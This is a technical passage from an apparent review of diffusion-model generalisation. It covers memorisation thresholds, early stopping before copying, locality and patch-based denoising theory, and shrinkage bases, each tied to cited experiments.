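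Suppose first that noise draws are unlimited. When r is far below n, the network learns the true score well. Around r = n, the error on new data rises rapidly. When r is far above n, the network is close to the empirical score, with a small training error and a large error on new data. The threshold r = n corresponds to P = nd trained weights, or one weight for every number in the training set.

With a single noise draw per image, however, the error on new data peaks at r = n and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern known as double descent. At low noise, this error stays at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited draws, and the network doesn't memorise.

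With one noisy version of a training image, the network has a single point to fit, as in ordinary regression. Many noisy versions surround the image, and a large network trained on them learns to pull nearby samples towards it. If the network has fewer than n features, extra noise draws help by reducing the randomness in its estimate of the true score.

George and colleagues checked the theory by generating samples. With 50 noise draws per training sample, copying was frequent when r exceeded n and absent when it didn't. However, they started generation from lightly noised training samples instead of pure noise, which made copying easier. They also trained two sizes of U-Net on pictures of clothing. Copying increased with the size of the network relative to n and, in the larger network, also with m.

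Ordinary training draws new noise on every pass through the data, so m grows with the length of training. The 40,000 passes in the CIFAR-10 measurements amount to about 40,000 noise draws per image. With a shorter run, the same networks would probably have appeared to have less capacity.

### Parameters per stored number

The two simple models agree closely on how much capacity memorisation takes. In the mixture model, a component's centre consists of d numbers, so the switch at M = (4/5)n happens at about 0.8 parameters for every number in the training set. With random features it happens at 1. We can calculate the same ratio for trained networks, counting one number for each brightness value in each image:

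| Network and data | n | Parameters per number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide U-Net on CIFAR-10 (Gu and colleagues) | 5,000 | 14 | About 90% copies |
| U-Net on CIFAR-10 (Marion and Wu) | 2,048 | 15 | New images, later copies |
| U-Net on faces (Kadkhodaie and colleagues) | 100 | 12 | Almost exact copies |
| The same | 1,000 | 1.2 | Distorted training images |
| The same | 100,000 | 0.01 | New faces |
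| EDM on CIFAR-10, no labels (Gu and colleagues) | 50,000 | 0.4 | No copies |
| The same, with unique labels | 50,000 | 0.4 | More than 65% copies |

For networks without unique labels, the results fit a threshold somewhere between 1 and 12 parameters per number in the training set. The comparison is rough because the networks trained for different lengths of time and the studies tested for copying differently. It still makes the capacity explanation plausible for the face networks. With 7.6 million parameters for 640 million brightness values, they were probably far too small to memorise 100,000 faces.

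The last row shows that the ratio isn't a hard limit. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so an image takes less space to store than its number of pixels suggests, and a copy doesn't have to be exact to count. EDM evidently had enough capacity to memorise most of CIFAR-10, although the layer that processes the labels added some parameters. Without labels, it may have failed to copy training images because identifying the right image from a noisy input is harder than storing it.

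### Networks that have enough capacity to copy

Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because many networks large enough to memorise their training set still generate new images for much of their training. The U-Net of Marion and Wu in the table is one example. The same happened with text in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, where a diffusion model with about 165 million parameters, trained on at most 262,144 tokens, improved on unseen text before it began to reproduce its training text.

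A model's size also affects how soon copying begins. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network of width 4,096 had memorised more than 95% of its training examples after 4,000 passes, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000. If training stops early, a network that can't memorise its training set looks the same as one that hasn't done so yet. Marion and Wu think that with large datasets, the network usually just hasn't memorised them yet, because the time before copying begins grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples.

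Marion and Wu compared U-Nets of five sizes, from 3 million to 201 million parameters. The larger networks began copying sooner but reached higher peak fidelity. This is evidence against the idea that models generalise mainly because they are too small to copy, since shrinking them should then help. Shrinking the model or enlarging the dataset postpones copying, but only enlarging the dataset also improves the images.

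## Training time: new samples first, copies later

A network with enough capacity to memorise its training set doesn't do so straight away. For example, a network trained on 1,024 faces can generate new faces after 100,000 training steps and near-copies of the training faces after 1.6 million. Whether a model copies depends on when training stops as well as on the number of training samples.

### A model that learns the distribution and then loses it

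Yang and E worked this out for a model simple enough to follow from the first step to the limit of endless training. Their bias potential model starts with the uniform distribution on the cube [−1, 1]^d and reweights it:

q(x) = e^(−V(x)) / Z.

The constant Z makes the total probability 1, and V is a two-layer network whose first layer computes fixed random features of x. Training adjusts only the second layer, by gradient descent on the KL divergence.

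Suppose that some setting of the second layer's weights represents p exactly, and let R be the distance from the starting weights to that setting. After training for a time t, with probability at least 1 − δ, KL(p ‖ q) is at most

R²/(2t) + 2t · [4√(2 log 2d) + √(2 log(2/δ))] / √n.

The first term is what the model still has to learn, and it shrinks with time. The second is the error from training on a sample instead of on p, and it grows in proportion to t. The average of a feature over n samples differs from its true average by about √(log d / n), so training constantly moves the weights in a slightly wrong direction. The best time to stop is when the two terms are equal, which happens at a time proportional to n^(1/4). The remaining error is then of order R(log d / n)^(1/4), which hardly depends on the dimension.

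For R = 1, d = 1,024 and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees a TV error of 0.1 from about 36 billion samples, compared with 10^1026 for a general smooth density. But the features lie between 0 and 1, so if V starts at zero and R = 1, the densities of any two images differ by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. A photograph must be far more probable than a patch of static, so R would have to be much larger, and the number of samples grows as R⁴.

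If training never stops, the KL divergence goes to infinity. Yang and E proved that the model then either converges to the training set or keeps moving between several limits, none of which is p. In an experiment with 25 points on a line, the fit was best after 160 iterations, and by a million the density had concentrated around those points.

They also measured the lowest error during training for n = 25 to 200 samples in one to five dimensions. The error fell as n^(−0.7) to n^(−0.9), much faster than the guaranteed n^(−1/4), and the exponent did not appear to worsen as the dimension increased. Five dimensions is a weak test of whether dimension matters, but the KL divergence was too hard to compute in higher dimensions.

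### When good images appear and when copies appear

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) also followed diffusion models through training. They trained a 4-million-parameter U-Net on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. At intervals they generated 10,000 images, computed FID against test images, and counted copies using the ratio test with a threshold of 1/3.

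FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began at a later step, τ_mem, which was proportional to n:

τ_mem ≈ 300n.

The scaling also held for thresholds of 1/2 and 1/4. Training and test loss began to diverge somewhat before the first copies appeared, at a time also proportional to n.

Here is what the formula implies when n grows tenfold, and then tenfold again:

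| Training images | Good images from step | Copies from step | Length of the safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 steps |
| 10,240 | 100,000 | 3.1 million | 3.0 million steps |
| 102,400 | 100,000 | 31 million | 31 million steps |

The first tenfold increase in dataset size makes the safe window 14 times as long, because the window still starts at the same time. Below about 330 images there is no window, since copying begins before the generated images are good. The last row goes beyond the sizes that Bonnaire and colleagues tested. It probably also understates how safe a large dataset is, because a network with 4 million parameters would have only 0.04 parameters per pixel value and could hardly memorise so many faces, however long it trained.

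Memorisation takes longer on larger datasets even when each image appears equally often during training. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, so each image appeared once per step whatever n was, and τ_mem was still proportional to n. This rules out repetition as the explanation, although with a fixed batch size each image in a larger dataset does appear less often per step, which gives the network fewer chances to memorise it.

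They also varied the network's width, which changed its size from 260,000 to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width roughly halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the time until the network produced copies, so their ratio stayed the same. Except for the narrowest network, the smallest n with a safe window therefore barely depended on network size.

### Why the time to copies grows with n

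To explain the law, Bonnaire and colleagues used a random-feature network, in which r fixed features feed a trained second layer. George and colleagues had already calculated the state of this network at the end of training, and Bonnaire and colleagues calculated how it changes during training.

Gradient descent on such a network splits into independent directions, which are the eigenvectors of the features' correlation matrix. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the remaining error shrinks as e^(−cλt) for some constant c, so halving the eigenvalue doubles the learning time. When r is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the directions that affect the loss form two well-separated groups:

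- About d shared directions have eigenvalues of order r/d. They depend on the covariance of the true distribution and not on which samples the network saw.
- About n sample-specific directions have eigenvalues of order r/n. Learning them lowers the training loss and raises the test loss.

The network therefore learns the shared directions about n/d times faster than the part specific to each sample. This is because each sample's features include a part that is nearly perpendicular to the features of every other sample. The training loss is an average over n samples, so only one term, with weight 1/n, trains the network along that part, whereas every sample trains it along the shared directions. A dataset ten times larger makes the gradient towards each individual sample ten times weaker, even if every sample appears at every step.

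Between the two learning times, training and test loss are equal. The error in the score during this period falls as the dataset size n grows, scaling as about n^(−0.59) in simulations.

This convincingly explains the delay, but it explains little of what a real network learns during it. The shared directions depend only on the data's covariance, which is not enough to describe an eye or a nose. The analysis also treats each noise level separately, whereas a practical network handles all of them at once.

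### The same law in other models

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) also found, independently, in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* that copying begins at a time roughly proportional to n. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs for 262,144 steps. By the end, the copying rate ranged from 100% for the smaller datasets to 1% for the largest. When they stopped training on 16,384 photographs at τ_mem, the network had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies, although it had about ten parameters for every pixel value in its training set.

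The law also held for a text model trained on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 characters long. Favero and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned images and saw new images first and copies later. They used only one dataset size, so the result supports this order but can't test the proportionality.

The constant of proportionality varies widely. Favero and colleagues chose a stopping time of 8,192 steps for Stable Diffusion, or one step per training image, compared with 300 steps per image for the faces. The networks, batch sizes and optimisers all differed, and Stable Diffusion had already trained on a huge dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues found that switching to Adam, the optimiser most developers use, made both of their times much shorter. A developer can use the law to scale a stopping time from one dataset size to another, but has to measure the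 constant first.

### Stopping before copying doesn't guarantee fidelity

Favero and colleagues used the random hierarchy model, the artificial grammar described earlier, to work out what a network has learned by the time copying begins. The time to learn each level of rules is proportional to the number of samples that level requires. This time depends on the grammar but not on n, while the time before copying begins grows with n. The result is a phase diagram of n against training time with three regions: partial generalisation, full generalisation and memorisation.

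Learning the whole grammar takes about 4,096 samples when it has three levels, 16 symbols and four rules per symbol. A network trained on 256 sequences produced output that followed all the rules only once it was copying its training sequences, which are all valid. A network trained on 16,384 sequences produced new sequences before it began copying, and more than 85% of them were valid.

Learning one five-level grammar requires about 10,000 samples, and a network trained on 1,024 never learned the top two levels. Two networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 samples still agreed closely until they began copying their training data, another case in which models agreed without having learned the distribution.

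The training time needed to generate good images is therefore constant in n only for structure that the model can learn from a dataset of that size. With a small dataset, the model generates new images within the safe window, but their quality is limited, and training longer within the window doesn't help it learn the missing structure.

### Four sweeps on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu tested these predictions by varying dataset size, network size, batch size and learning rate separately. They took copying to start at the step where test loss diverges from training loss. They measured fidelity by the lowest sliced Wasserstein distance reached before that step.

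| Change | Start of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More images (2,048 to 16,384) | Later, in proportion to n | Better |
| Larger network (3 million to 201 million parameters) | Sooner | Better |
| Larger batches (16 to 128 images) | Sooner, in inverse proportion to batch size | Worse |
| Higher learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0004) | Later than proportional scaling predicts | Better |

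The effect of dataset size matched the theory well. When Marion and Wu divided training time by n, the curves for datasets of different sizes coincided until copying began. After that, copying increased more slowly in the larger datasets.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that width speeds up learning and copying equally. A smaller network therefore doesn't get a proportionally longer period in which it generates new images without copying, and its best images are worse. A developer who wants to avoid copies would do better to stop training a large network early than to train a small one for longer.

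The batch-size result can't hold for all batch sizes if the findings of Bonnaire and colleagues are right. If copying always began at a step proportional to n divided by the batch size, then with the whole dataset in each batch, it would begin at the same step for every n. Bonnaire and colleagues found that it began later for larger datasets. The inverse proportionality may break down somewhere above 128 images per batch, or depend on the optimiser, since Marion and Wu used Adam.

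The biggest surprise was that FID fell, rose and fell again in Marion and Wu's run with 2,048 images, whether they measured it against training or test images. Before running the experiments, they had expected FID to fall along with the loss and then rise once copying began. In the middle phase of the run, the network had a low training loss but generated images whose distribution was far from the real one.

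This double descent differs from the kind in supervised learning, which would separate training from test results. Marion and Wu suspected that it arose because the network learned different noise levels at different speeds, but splitting the loss by noise level showed no clear pattern, and the cause is still unknown. They point out that one of the FID curves published by Bonnaire and colleagues, for 1,024 faces, has the same shape, but they didn't see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet. The effect makes FID a risky guide to when to stop training, because the second fall may come from copying, which also gives a low FID.

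### Large learning rates

Marion and Wu's result on learning rates fits a theorem in *Taking a Big Step*. Near a minimum of the loss, in a direction with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so gradient descent can settle only at minima whose curvature is below 2/η.

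The empirical score is hard to reach under this limit, because a network that reproduces the score's steep slopes at low noise sits at a sharply curved minimum. The theorem applies to one-dimensional data and a two-layer network. If σ is small enough and the learning rate exceeds a certain multiple of σ², the loss at any stable minimum is at least a fixed amount above the lowest possible loss.

That amount is tiny. It is proportional to σ^20 under the limit the paper suggests for the network's weights. So the theorem rules out perfect memorisation, but a network could satisfy it and still generate near-copies.

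The paper's experiments show a larger effect. With ten training points in the plane, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.05 generated points close to the training data, while one trained at a rate of 2 generated points that fit the true Gaussian better. However, a high learning rate pushes the network towards a linear score, which always generates a Gaussian. This is ideal for Gaussian data, but for faces it would produce only blurry variations on the average face.

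Marion and Wu found better fidelity at higher learning rates on photographs, but the improvement appeared during training, while the theorem describes where training settles. In the face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, copying began at a fixed learning rate, so an ordinary learning rate evidently doesn't prevent it.

### Learning where the data lie before learning their density

If images lie on a manifold of dimension k, a network could generate new images after learning only where the manifold is. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) argue in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* that this is easier than learning the density on the manifold. As with a flat subspace, the score near the manifold has one part that points straight back to the manifold and another that depends on the density. Only the first part grows without limit as σ goes to zero, so at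 low noise a network can get the density badly wrong and still send samples to the manifold.

Shen and colleagues measure success by coverage. A model covers the manifold at scale r if every region of radius r receives at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The n training images alone leave gaps of about n^(−1/k). For a manifold with β well-behaved derivatives, Shen and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a crude score at low noise comes close to a distribution with coverage at a scale of about

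n^(−β/(4k)),

which is finer than the training set's if β is above 4. The density along the manifold needs no smoothness at all, as long as it stays between two positive constants.

Ignoring constants, for k = 20 and 100,000 images, the training set leaves gaps of 0.56, while the model's scale is 0.32 for β = 8 and 0.06 for β = 20. So the advantage is large only for a very smooth manifold. Coverage is also a much weaker goal than learning the distribution, because a model could achieve it while generating glasses a tenth as often as it should.

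The theorem assumes an accurate score at higher noise and, at low noise, considers only scores that point towards some smooth k-dimensional surface through the training images. Such a score can't collapse onto a single image, so the assumptions rule out copying. The theorem doesn't follow training step by step, so the evidence that networks learn the manifold first comes from an experiment in the same paper. Early in training, generated samples moved quickly towards the manifold and the learned score lined up with the direction to it, while the copying rate stayed low.

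### How much of the absence of copying this explains

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why diffusion models don't copy in large-scale use: developers stop training long before τ_mem. The evidence for this explanation is strong for copying of the training set as a whole. Three groups found the same proportionality in models of very different sizes, for both images and text, and the random-feature model explains it.

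Extrapolating to large models is less certain because the largest dataset in these experiments had 32,768 images. In Marion and Wu's batch-size range, the law implies that copying starts after a fixed number of passes through the data. A model trained for only a few passes through hundreds of millions of images should then avoid copying, but one trained for many passes might not.

A single τ_mem for a dataset also leaves out large differences in how soon the network copies each image. By the random-feature argument, an image that appears 100 times in the training set has 100 times as much influence on training as a unique one, so the network should start copying it about 100 times sooner. This may be why Stable Diffusion copied heavily duplicated images but otherwise produced new ones.

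Even without duplicates in the training set, a network copies some samples earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* trained networks on 20,000 distinct sequences generated by a grammar in which some rules were more common than others. The networks reproduced sequences made of common parts earlier than those made of rare parts. The study also trained a network on 10,000 CelebA faces, using 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how typical each face was. Again, the network copied typical faces first. One might expect the opposite, since unusual examples contribute most to the remaining loss once a network has learned the general pattern.

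The study also measured copying of fragments. A model that has learned the grammar will sometimes produce fragments from its training set by chance, so the measure subtracts this:

λ = (share of generated fragments found in the training set − f) / (1 − f),

where f is the share of all valid fragments that the training set contains. If the training set contains 20% of the valid fragments but 60% of the generated fragments come from it, λ is 0.5. In the experiments, λ rose before the networks had copied any complete sequence.

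As copying set in, the networks also began to overuse common rules and neglect rare ones. The face model's faces also became more typical for a time, after FID had reached a good level but before most of the copying. This phase lasted longer in a network with 63 million parameters than in one with 109 million, which is another drawback of using a smaller network to avoid copies. In the grammar, the test loss generally began to rise before the networks overused common rules, so early stopping would have avoided the problem. But the two events were close together, so a developer who saves the network only occasionally could easily miss the gap.

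Garnier-Brun and colleagues pose a more serious challenge to early stopping, because the bias they found begins while the test loss is still falling. Besides comparing networks trained on separate faces, they tested for bias directly in an artificial grammar. They added noise to a sequence, had the network remove it, and measured how much of the original it recovered. At a checkpoint before the test loss reached its minimum, the network recovered training and unseen sequences equally well. At the minimum, it recovered unseen sequences better than before, but training sequences better still. Stopping earlier would therefore have avoided the bias but left a less accurate model.

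This timing disagrees with the experiments of Favero and colleagues, in which networks trained on separate data began to diverge only when copying started. Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged over 15 networks, so they may have detected a smaller effect. Their grammar also had rules of very unequal probability, which a network learns gradually, whereas it learns the equally likely rules of Favero and colleagues in clearer steps.

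The bias also depends on n. In experiments by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, the biased phase was long with 5,000 training sequences, shorter with 12,000 and negligible with 70,000, which was enough data for the network to learn every level of the grammar. They tested only 1,024 face images, so it is unclear how many photographs would be needed for the bias to disappear.

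## Locality: how the architecture reduces what must be learned

Early stopping explains why a large network doesn't copy its training set, but not why its output looks like a face before copying begins. Most functions that miss the exact minimum of the training loss would produce blur or static. The architecture is part of the explanation. In a convolutional network, each layer computes its output at a pixel from a few neighbouring pixels, using the same weights everywhere in the image. Computing the empirical score requires comparing the whole noisy image with every training image. A network built from local operations can't easily do that, and instead learns a function that combines pieces of many images.

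### A denoiser restricted to patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out the best denoiser whose output at each pixel depends only on a square patch around that pixel. The training loss is a sum of squared errors over pixels, so each pixel has its own regression problem. The solution at pixel u is

f(y)ᵤ = Σ wᵢ(u) xᵢ(u),

where xᵢ(u) is the value of pixel u in training image i. The wᵢ(u) are softmax weights as before, except that they depend only on the distance between the patch of y around u and the same patch of xᵢ.

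At low noise, the weights at each pixel still collapse onto a single training image. The empirical score uses the same weights for every pixel, so they collapse onto the same image everywhere. Here, distant pixels have different patches, so their weights can collapse onto different images. The hair might come from one training photograph and the chin from another.

This model, the local score machine, can reuse a patch only in its original position. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so shifting its input shifts its output, a property called equivariance. Adding this constraint gives the equivariant local score machine, which compares each noisy patch with the patches at all positions in all training images. Without locality, an equivariant model could generate only shifted copies of whole training images.

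Kamb and Ganguli also proved that if generation converges, each pixel of the finished image has the same value as the central pixel of some training patch. No other training patch is closer to the generated patch around that pixel.

The simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The rule requires every pixel to be black or white and to match the majority colour of its patch. A black 4-by-4 square without its corner pixels satisfies the rule on a white background. A 32-by-32 image has room for 25 of these shapes, each present or absent, so the rule allows more than 33 million images from a training set of two.

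If the true distribution contains only plain black and plain white images, nearly all of these new images are wrong. Locality makes new images easy to produce, but they match the true distribution only if distant parts of real images vary almost independently, given the parts between them.

### Predicting the output of trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by generating images from the same starting noise with their formula and with trained networks, then comparing the results. The networks were U-Nets, which shrink and then enlarge the image, and ResNets, a convolutional architecture that doesn't. Neither had attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. In the trained networks, the region that affects a pixel shrank during generation, to less than about five pixels across in the late stages, so the formula used patches that shrank in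 the same way.

The table gives the median r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounted for:

| Images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.96 | 0.90 |

(These are the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives slightly higher values for CIFAR-10 and clothing.) Few theories of neural networks are tested this strictly, since the formula has to predict individual images. However, the patch sizes came from the trained networks, so the predictions partly depend on the networks they are tested against.

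How a network handles the edges of an image affects what it generates. Networks usually surround an image with zeros, which lets them detect when a pixel is near an edge, and the formula accounts for this. When the researchers instead joined opposite edges, both the networks trained on digits and the formula produced something more like texture.

On faces, the U-Net matched the version of the formula without equivariance better, so it had evidently learned where in the image each pixel was. The ResNet, whose faces were less structured, couldn't learn this near the centre because at any one step its output at a pixel depends on a region of at most 17 by 17 pixels.

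The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. On pictures of clothing, networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula did so too when given the same noise. Late in generation, a patch five pixels wide contains no information about how many legs appear in the rest of the picture.

Most modern image models have attention layers. For a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's median r² was 0.77 over 100 images, against 0.48 for the empirical score. In the largest group of images, the network appeared to turn part of the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object and smooth the background. Locality explains much of what such a network generates, but not why its objects are coherent.

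### Why distant pixels carry little weight

The theory does not determine the patch size. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) notes that one has to specify it as a parameter.

In *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) chose the patch size from the images alone. According to Hunt and colleagues, they used the best linear denoiser, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. For each output pixel, this denoiser assigns a weight to every input pixel. The weights concentrate in a region around the output pixel because nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and distant ones less so. Local models with patches about the size of this region generated reasonable images, even at moderately large resolutions.

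Locality can therefore come from the statistics of images as well as from the architecture. Even in a network that can use the whole image, these statistics would favor relying mostly on nearby pixels. The method failed on MNIST, though, where the mean and covariance leave out much of the structure.

### How much information a patch can safely carry

Large patches bring back the problem of the empirical score, because a large enough patch identifies the training image it came from. Hunt and colleagues proved that their threshold for whole images carries over to patches, and to any other model in which each pixel's denoiser receives only part of the noisy image and makes the best possible use of the training set. Let I be the information that this partial observation contains about the clean image. As before, the model memorises when

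I > ln n,

and generalises when I is smaller.

After the observation, about n·e^(−I) training images remain plausible. If this number is much larger than 1, the denoiser averages over many images and its output hardly depends on any one of them.

For a patch of L by L grey pixels that are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the earlier formula applies with L² in place of d:

I = (L²/2) ln(1 + 1/σ²).

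With L = 5 and σ = 1, this is 12.5 × ln 2, or about 8.7, so the threshold is n = 2^12.5, or about 5,800 images. With 100,000 images, about 17 candidates remain plausible, so the denoiser generalises at this noise level. The threshold rises quickly with patch size. It is 24 million images for a 7-by-7 patch and 10^154 for a whole 32-by-32 image, as in the section on memorisation.

Here, "memorise" means that the denoiser at one pixel relies on one training image, which is a narrower meaning than in the tests for copying. If distant pixels rely on different images, the result is a mosaic that a copy detector would count as new. The mosaic would still depend on the training set, so two models trained on separate sets would generate different images.

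The proof uses the random energy model from physics, treating the mismatch between the observation and each training image as an energy. Its result becomes exact as ln n goes to infinity, with corrections of order ln(ln n)/ln n. For 100,000 images this ratio is still about 0.2, so the change may be fairly gradual in practice.

Hunt and colleagues tested the criterion on 5-by-5 patches from CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with training sets of 256 to 16,384 images. They measured how much the observation reduced the entropy of the softmax weights from ln n, its value when all images are equally likely. As the noise fell, this reduction grew and then levelled off at ln n, as predicted. For real images they could calculate only an upper limit on I, from the data's covariance, but the measured reduction stayed close to that limit before levelling off.

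### The critical patch size

Setting I equal to ln n gives the largest patch that avoids memorisation:

L_c = √(2 ln n / ln(1 + 1/σ²)).

When the noise is strong, ln(1 + 1/σ²) is close to 1/σ², so L_c is about σ√(2 ln n). In other words, each pixel then supplies about 1/(2σ²) of information, and L² of them together may supply at most ln n. In pixels, the formula gives:

| Noise σ | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 10 million |
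|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 48 | 57 |
| 5 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

A hundred times as much data enlarges the safe patch only slightly, and the noise level affects its size far more. A model can therefore use most of the image at the start of generation, when the overall layout forms, but must use smaller patches as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli's networks also used smaller patches as the noise fell.

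Pixels in photographs are correlated, so a patch carries less information than the same number of independent pixels. Hunt and colleagues prove that the critical size is then at least as large as the formula gives. They also prove that the critical size still grows in proportion to σ√(ln n) at high noise for a broad class of images whose statistics are the same at every position.

A patch can also be too small. In one example with σ = 1, patches of 5 by 5 pixels performed about equally on a training image and an unseen one, but not well on either. Patches of 7 by 7 pixels gave the best result on the unseen image. With much larger patches, the model restored the training image perfectly but failed on the unseen one.

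### Why larger images may need little more data

A useful denoiser needs patches large enough to separate the image from the noise. Break an image into waves of different frequencies ω. In photographs, the power of a wave falls roughly as

1/ω^(2−ε),

where ε, which here describes the images and isn't an error, is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. When ε = 0, every doubling of frequency contains the same total variance, so the image has the same statistics at every magnification. Such images are called scale-invariant. (The paper's introduction gives the exponent as 2 + ε, but its derivation uses 2 − ε.)

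White noise has the same power σ² at every frequency. Long waves stand out above it and short ones don't. The two are equal at a wavelength proportional to σ^(2/(2−ε)), and a good linear denoiser needs patches of about this width. Call the width L. Then σ is proportional to L^(1−ε/2), and the critical patch size σ√(ln n) is proportional to L^(1−ε/2)·√(ln n). For this to be at least L, we need

ln n ≥ c·L^ε

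for some constant c. The largest patch is the whole image, so L can be as large as the image's side.

For scale-invariant images, L^ε is 1 whatever the size of the image, so larger images need no more data. For real photographs, the increase depends strongly on ε. Suppose 100,000 images are just enough at 32 by 32 pixels. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the model would need about 12 million images if ε = 0.1, but 10^14 if ε = 0.3. Both figures are far below the 10^5120 images needed if ln n grew in proportion to the number of pixels, as it does for the full empirical score. Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of even the slower growth. On small images of faces, objects and digits, the patch size needed for denoising and the critical size closely tracked each other.

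Satisfying the inequality ensures that a local model can use the correlations between pairs of pixels without memorising, but not that it learns the distribution. A Gaussian with the same power spectrum as photographs would also satisfy the inequality, but its samples would look like clouds.

### The match early in training

Hunt and colleagues also compared local models with networks that have much less built-in locality: U-Nets with attention, and diffusion transformers, which divide the image into blocks and process them mainly with attention. They trained both on 10,000 images from each of four datasets (faces, objects, clothing and digits). This time they chose the local models' patch sizes using about 2,000 images set aside from the training set, instead of fitting them to the networks' outputs.

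The agreement was closest after about 10 to 30 passes through the data, with a median r² of around 0.9, and then slowly declined. In this early period, the local model, the U-Net and the transformer generated nearly the same image from the same noise, regardless of which half of the data each had used. This extends the earlier experiment on separate training sets, because the local model is a formula that needs no training.

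The result supports the view of Lukoianov and colleagues that image statistics can make a network local, since a transformer's architecture does little to force locality. It also adds to the account of early stopping, because a network whose training stops early has often learned approximately what the best local denoiser would do, which is more than the covariance that the random-feature theory describes.

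The later decline has at least two possible causes. The networks could be learning relations between distant parts of the image, which would improve the images they generate, or they could be starting to memorise the training set. With only 10,000 training images, both are plausible. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other biases that come from the architecture or training, such as a tendency towards linear functions.

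### Denoising as shrinkage

Locality reduces the dimension of the problem from 1,024 for a 32-by-32 image to 25 for a 5-by-5 patch. By the worst-case formula, learning an arbitrary density with bounded slope in 25 dimensions to a TV error of 0.1 would still take 10^27 samples. A network that learns from far fewer must also rely on the structure of photographic patches, which are mostly smooth areas separated by edges.

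Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied this by examining what their denoisers did to individual images. They had left out all additive constants from the networks, so for a given noisy image y the output is approximately

f(y) = Σ λⱼ ⟨y, eⱼ⟩ eⱼ.

The eⱼ are perpendicular patterns of length 1, and ⟨y, eⱼ⟩ is the amount of pattern j in the noisy image. The network multiplies each amount by a factor λⱼ, usually between 0 and 1, and adds the patterns together in their new amounts. Both the patterns and the factors depend on y. To find them, the researchers computed the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel.

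Shrinkage of this kind works well if a few patterns contain most of the image. Suppose an image contains four patterns in the amounts 10, 3, 0.5 and 0.1, and each is measured with noise of variance σ² = 1. For a pattern with amount a, the best factor is a²/(a² + σ²), which gives 0.99, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.01. These factors reduce the total expected squared error from 4 to 2.1. If the same image were spread evenly over four other patterns, the best factors would all be about 0.96 and the error would fall only to 3.9.

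So the choice of patterns matters a lot. The ideal first pattern would be the clean image, but a denoiser can't find that from a noisy image. It has to choose from a limited collection, and the limit helps because noise has less influence on the choice when there are fewer patterns.

For networks trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face or filled its smooth regions. Patterns with smaller λⱼ had higher frequencies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases and propose that convolutional networks have a built-in bias toward them.

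### Data that suit these bases, and data that don't

A preference should help on some kinds of data and do harm on others. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this first on synthetic images in which smooth regions meet along smooth contours. Mathematicians had already worked out how fast the best possible error falls with the noise for such images, and that bases similar to those of the networks achieve it. Let α measure the smoothness of the regions and contours. In the best basis, the squared amount of the j-th pattern falls as j^(−(α+1)). The patterns that rise above the noise then number about σ^(−2/(α+1)), and each contributes an error of about σ², which gives a total of order

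σ^(2α/(α+1)).

Networks trained on 100,000 of these images came close to this rate for several values of α. This is direct evidence of low bias, which agreement between networks can't provide.

The second test used pictures of a single disk. Five numbers determine each picture: two for the disk's position, one for its size, and one each for the brightness of the disk and the background. The pictures therefore lie on a manifold of dimension k = 5. At low noise, the best denoiser should keep five patterns, one for each way the picture can change, and remove everything else, so its squared error would be 5σ².

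After training on 100,000 disks, the network's first five patterns closely matched the ideal ones. But the network also kept other patterns, which were waves along the edge of the disk and across the background. Along with these patterns, it kept some of the noise. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell, so the error fell more slowly than σ².

The manifold explanation does not easily account for this. Tang and Yang proved that diffusion models adapt to a manifold without any loss in the convergence rate, so a five-dimensional manifold with 100,000 samples should be an easy case. But their theorem concerns the lowest-loss network in a class designed for the purpose, while a trained U-Net has inductive biases that don't quite suit the disks.

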